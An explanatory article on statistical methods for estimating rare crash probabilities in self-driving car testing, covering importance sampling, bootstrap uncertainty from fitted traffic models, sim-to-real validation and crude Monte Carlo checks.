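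The result is an upper bound on p, up to a small sampling error. In a simulation of one car following another, the method took about 1,000 trials and 400 seconds to check a limit of 1 in 100 million, and the researchers estimated that crude Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. But traffic often violates the assumption. A car that crosses a junction faster may clear it before the test vehicle arrives, so a more extreme speed can turn a collision into a miss. The researchers say their guarantee does not cover such cases.

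### Traffic fitted to limited recordings

Crude Monte Carlo and importance sampling both estimate the collision probability under the traffic model. If the tester fitted that model to too few recordings, both methods converge on the same wrong value.

*Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) measures this error with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would change if the data had come out slightly differently. The method draws a new data set of the same size from the recordings or the fitted model, refits the traffic model to it, and repeats this many times. Each refitted model gives a collision probability, and the middle 95 percent of these values form the interval.

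Simulating every refitted model separately would take a lot of computation, so the researchers reuse only the original trials. They multiply each score by the probability of that trial under the refitted model, divided by its probability under the original one.

One experiment checked the method on a case with a known answer, the 0.287-in-a-million probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 5 standard deviations. The tester does not know the mean or standard deviation and has to estimate them from recorded values.

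| Recorded values | Coverage of 95 percent interval, sampling error only | Coverage with refitting | Average width, sampling error only | Average width with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% | 0.083 in a million | 13.3 in a million |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% | 0.031 in a million | 0.885 in a million |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% | 0.027 in a million | 0.220 in a million |

With 10,000 recorded values, the usual interval has a relative half-width of about 5 percent and misses the true value four times out of five. The interval with refitting has a relative half-width of about 38 percent. The calculated probability of a rare event is very sensitive to the fitted curve, and overestimating the spread by 1 percent raises it by 29 percent.

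Huang and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated test of how an automated car responds to cut-ins. They fitted the traffic model to 12,304 lane changes from recordings of ordinary driving, with the car cutting in travelling at about 30 metres per second. With 100,000 accelerated trials, the method's upper limit for the crash probability was about 1.5 times as high as the limit based on sampling error alone. More trials narrowed the interval based on sampling error but not the interval with refitting.

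A tester can decide when further simulation is pointless by comparing the sampling error with the uncertainty from the recorded driving. If the recordings contribute an uncertainty of 38 percent, a sampling error of 30 percent brings the total to 48 percent, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Reducing the sampling error to 5 percent takes 36 times as many trials and lowers the total only to 38 percent, so collecting more recordings would help more.

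The method also assumes that the tester chose the right type of curve, and that choice can matter more than the amount of data. In the lane-change studies of 2016 and 2017, fitting different curves to the same recordings changed the estimated collision probability about ninefold. Two versions of the software tested in the same traffic model share most of this error, so a comparison between them is more reliable than either estimate alone.

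### From the simulator to the road

Even with a perfect traffic model, the simulator would still introduce error because it simplifies tyres, sensors and road surfaces. In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts: the sampling error in the simulator, the sampling error on the road, and the difference between the two true probabilities. More data reduces the sampling errors, but the remaining difference changes only if the simulator improves.

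They propose a test that a simulator passes if its estimate lies within a set tolerance of the road estimate with enough confidence. In their worked example, the event is a near miss and the tolerance is 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The calculated confidence is 83 percent, so the simulator fails. Doubling the simulated scenarios raises it to 91 percent. By the same calculation, even unlimited simulation would raise it only to about 92 percent if the estimates stayed the same, because there are only 500 road scenarios.

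After an improvement, the simulator passes with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, and the tester runs 50,000 scenarios. The estimate is 2.83 percent, with an interval from about 2.69 to 2.98 percent and a relative half-width of 0.05. But the tolerance is about 70 percent of the estimate, so the real uncertainty is about 14 times the relative half-width.

The test has almost no power to detect errors in the simulated collision rate. If p is 1 in a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include no collision. A simulator that makes collisions 100 times too common would also produce none in 82 percent of tests with 2,000 trials, so its collision count would usually match the road data exactly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that testers also need evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models. They add that missing a real hazard is far worse than simulating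 one that never occurs, so a fair test should not treat the two errors alike.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) combines a few real runs with many simulated ones. It uses a set of simulators to predict whether the next real result will be above or below the running estimate. A real run gets more weight when the predicted difference is large and the prediction is fairly certain. The final estimate is the weighted average of the real results, so the simulators affect only the weights.

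The method also keeps an imaginary balance that starts at 1, grows after a correct prediction and shrinks after a wrong one. If the predictions are worthless, the balance ends at 20 or more in at most 5 percent of tests, so a large balance is evidence that the simulators are useful.

Mahboob and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that moved a bucket about 10 centimetres, with 30 real runs per estimate. Most sets of simulators gave a more accurate estimate of the average placement error than the plain average did, but a deliberately skewed set did not. They do not yet have a guarantee of how close the practical version comes to the ideal one. The approach could help with measures such as average braking distance, but not with rare collisions, because 30 road runs would all score zero and so would any weighted average of them.

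### Chosen scenarios and changing software

Many developers test chosen situations instead of random traffic, and stop when they have covered a set share of the possible combinations. Zhao and colleagues object that a tester can cover every combination and still not know how often the vehicle will crash. The list of combinations is also partly arbitrary, since someone must choose how to divide continuous quantities such as speed into steps. They argue that when to stop should depend on how much remaining risk the assessor will accept.

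Chosen scenarios may find more faults than random driving, but those faults may matter less. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Their model shows that either approach can be more likely to find a given fault. Suppose a tester divides 10,000 trials equally among 100 types of situation, and a fault affects 1 percent of the cases of one type. The chosen scenarios then have a 63 percent chance of finding the fault, however common that type is on the road. With the same number of trials, random driving has a 1 percent chance if the type makes up 1 in 10,000 situations, and is almost certain to find the fault if the type makes up half of them.

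Once a developer fixes the fault, the old estimate applies only to the earlier version of the software, however small its relative half-width. Some models predict the new failure rate by extrapolating from the falling failure rate of earlier versions. Zhao and colleagues warn that no one can trust these models in advance, especially for very reliable software, and that they occasionally give seriously wrong predictions. Running a new simulation is safer and takes only hours with a fast simulator.

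### Crude Monte Carlo as the reference

Crude Monte Carlo needs no guess about where the collisions lie. Each type of collision occurs in proportion to its probability, so a type that accounts for half of p will make up about half of the collisions observed. If a run is too short, it has few collisions or none, and the tester can see the problem because the relative half-width is large or undefined. This is why researchers check faster methods against crude Monte Carlo, as Feng and colleagues did with 234 million episodes and Dietrich and colleagues with 100 million trials.

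An estimate from an accelerated test can be checked with fewer ordinary trials than a full measurement needs. Suppose the accelerated test gives p as 1 in a million. The tester runs 10 million ordinary trials, which should produce about ten collisions if the estimate is correct, and rejects the estimate if there are 16 or more. A correct estimate fails this check about 5 percent of the time, while an estimate of half the true value fails 84 percent of the time. At 600 trials a second, the check takes less than five hours, about a quarter of the time ordinary trials need to reach a relative half-width of 0.3. The check can't reveal errors in the traffic model or the simulator, because both runs share them.

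The check also applies only to the software version the tester ran. A new version may crash in a way that the altered traffic hardly ever produces, so the tester has to repeat the check after a major change.

For elaborate simulators, even the short check takes too long. The truck simulation that Warner and colleagues used would need 15 years for 10 million trials. Their search methods offer a partial alternative because they find collisions that crude Monte Carlo did not. Warner and colleagues group these collisions into a few typical patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of examples varies. A tester could look for each pattern in the altered traffic before trusting the resulting estimate, but this would not reveal a pattern that the search also missed.
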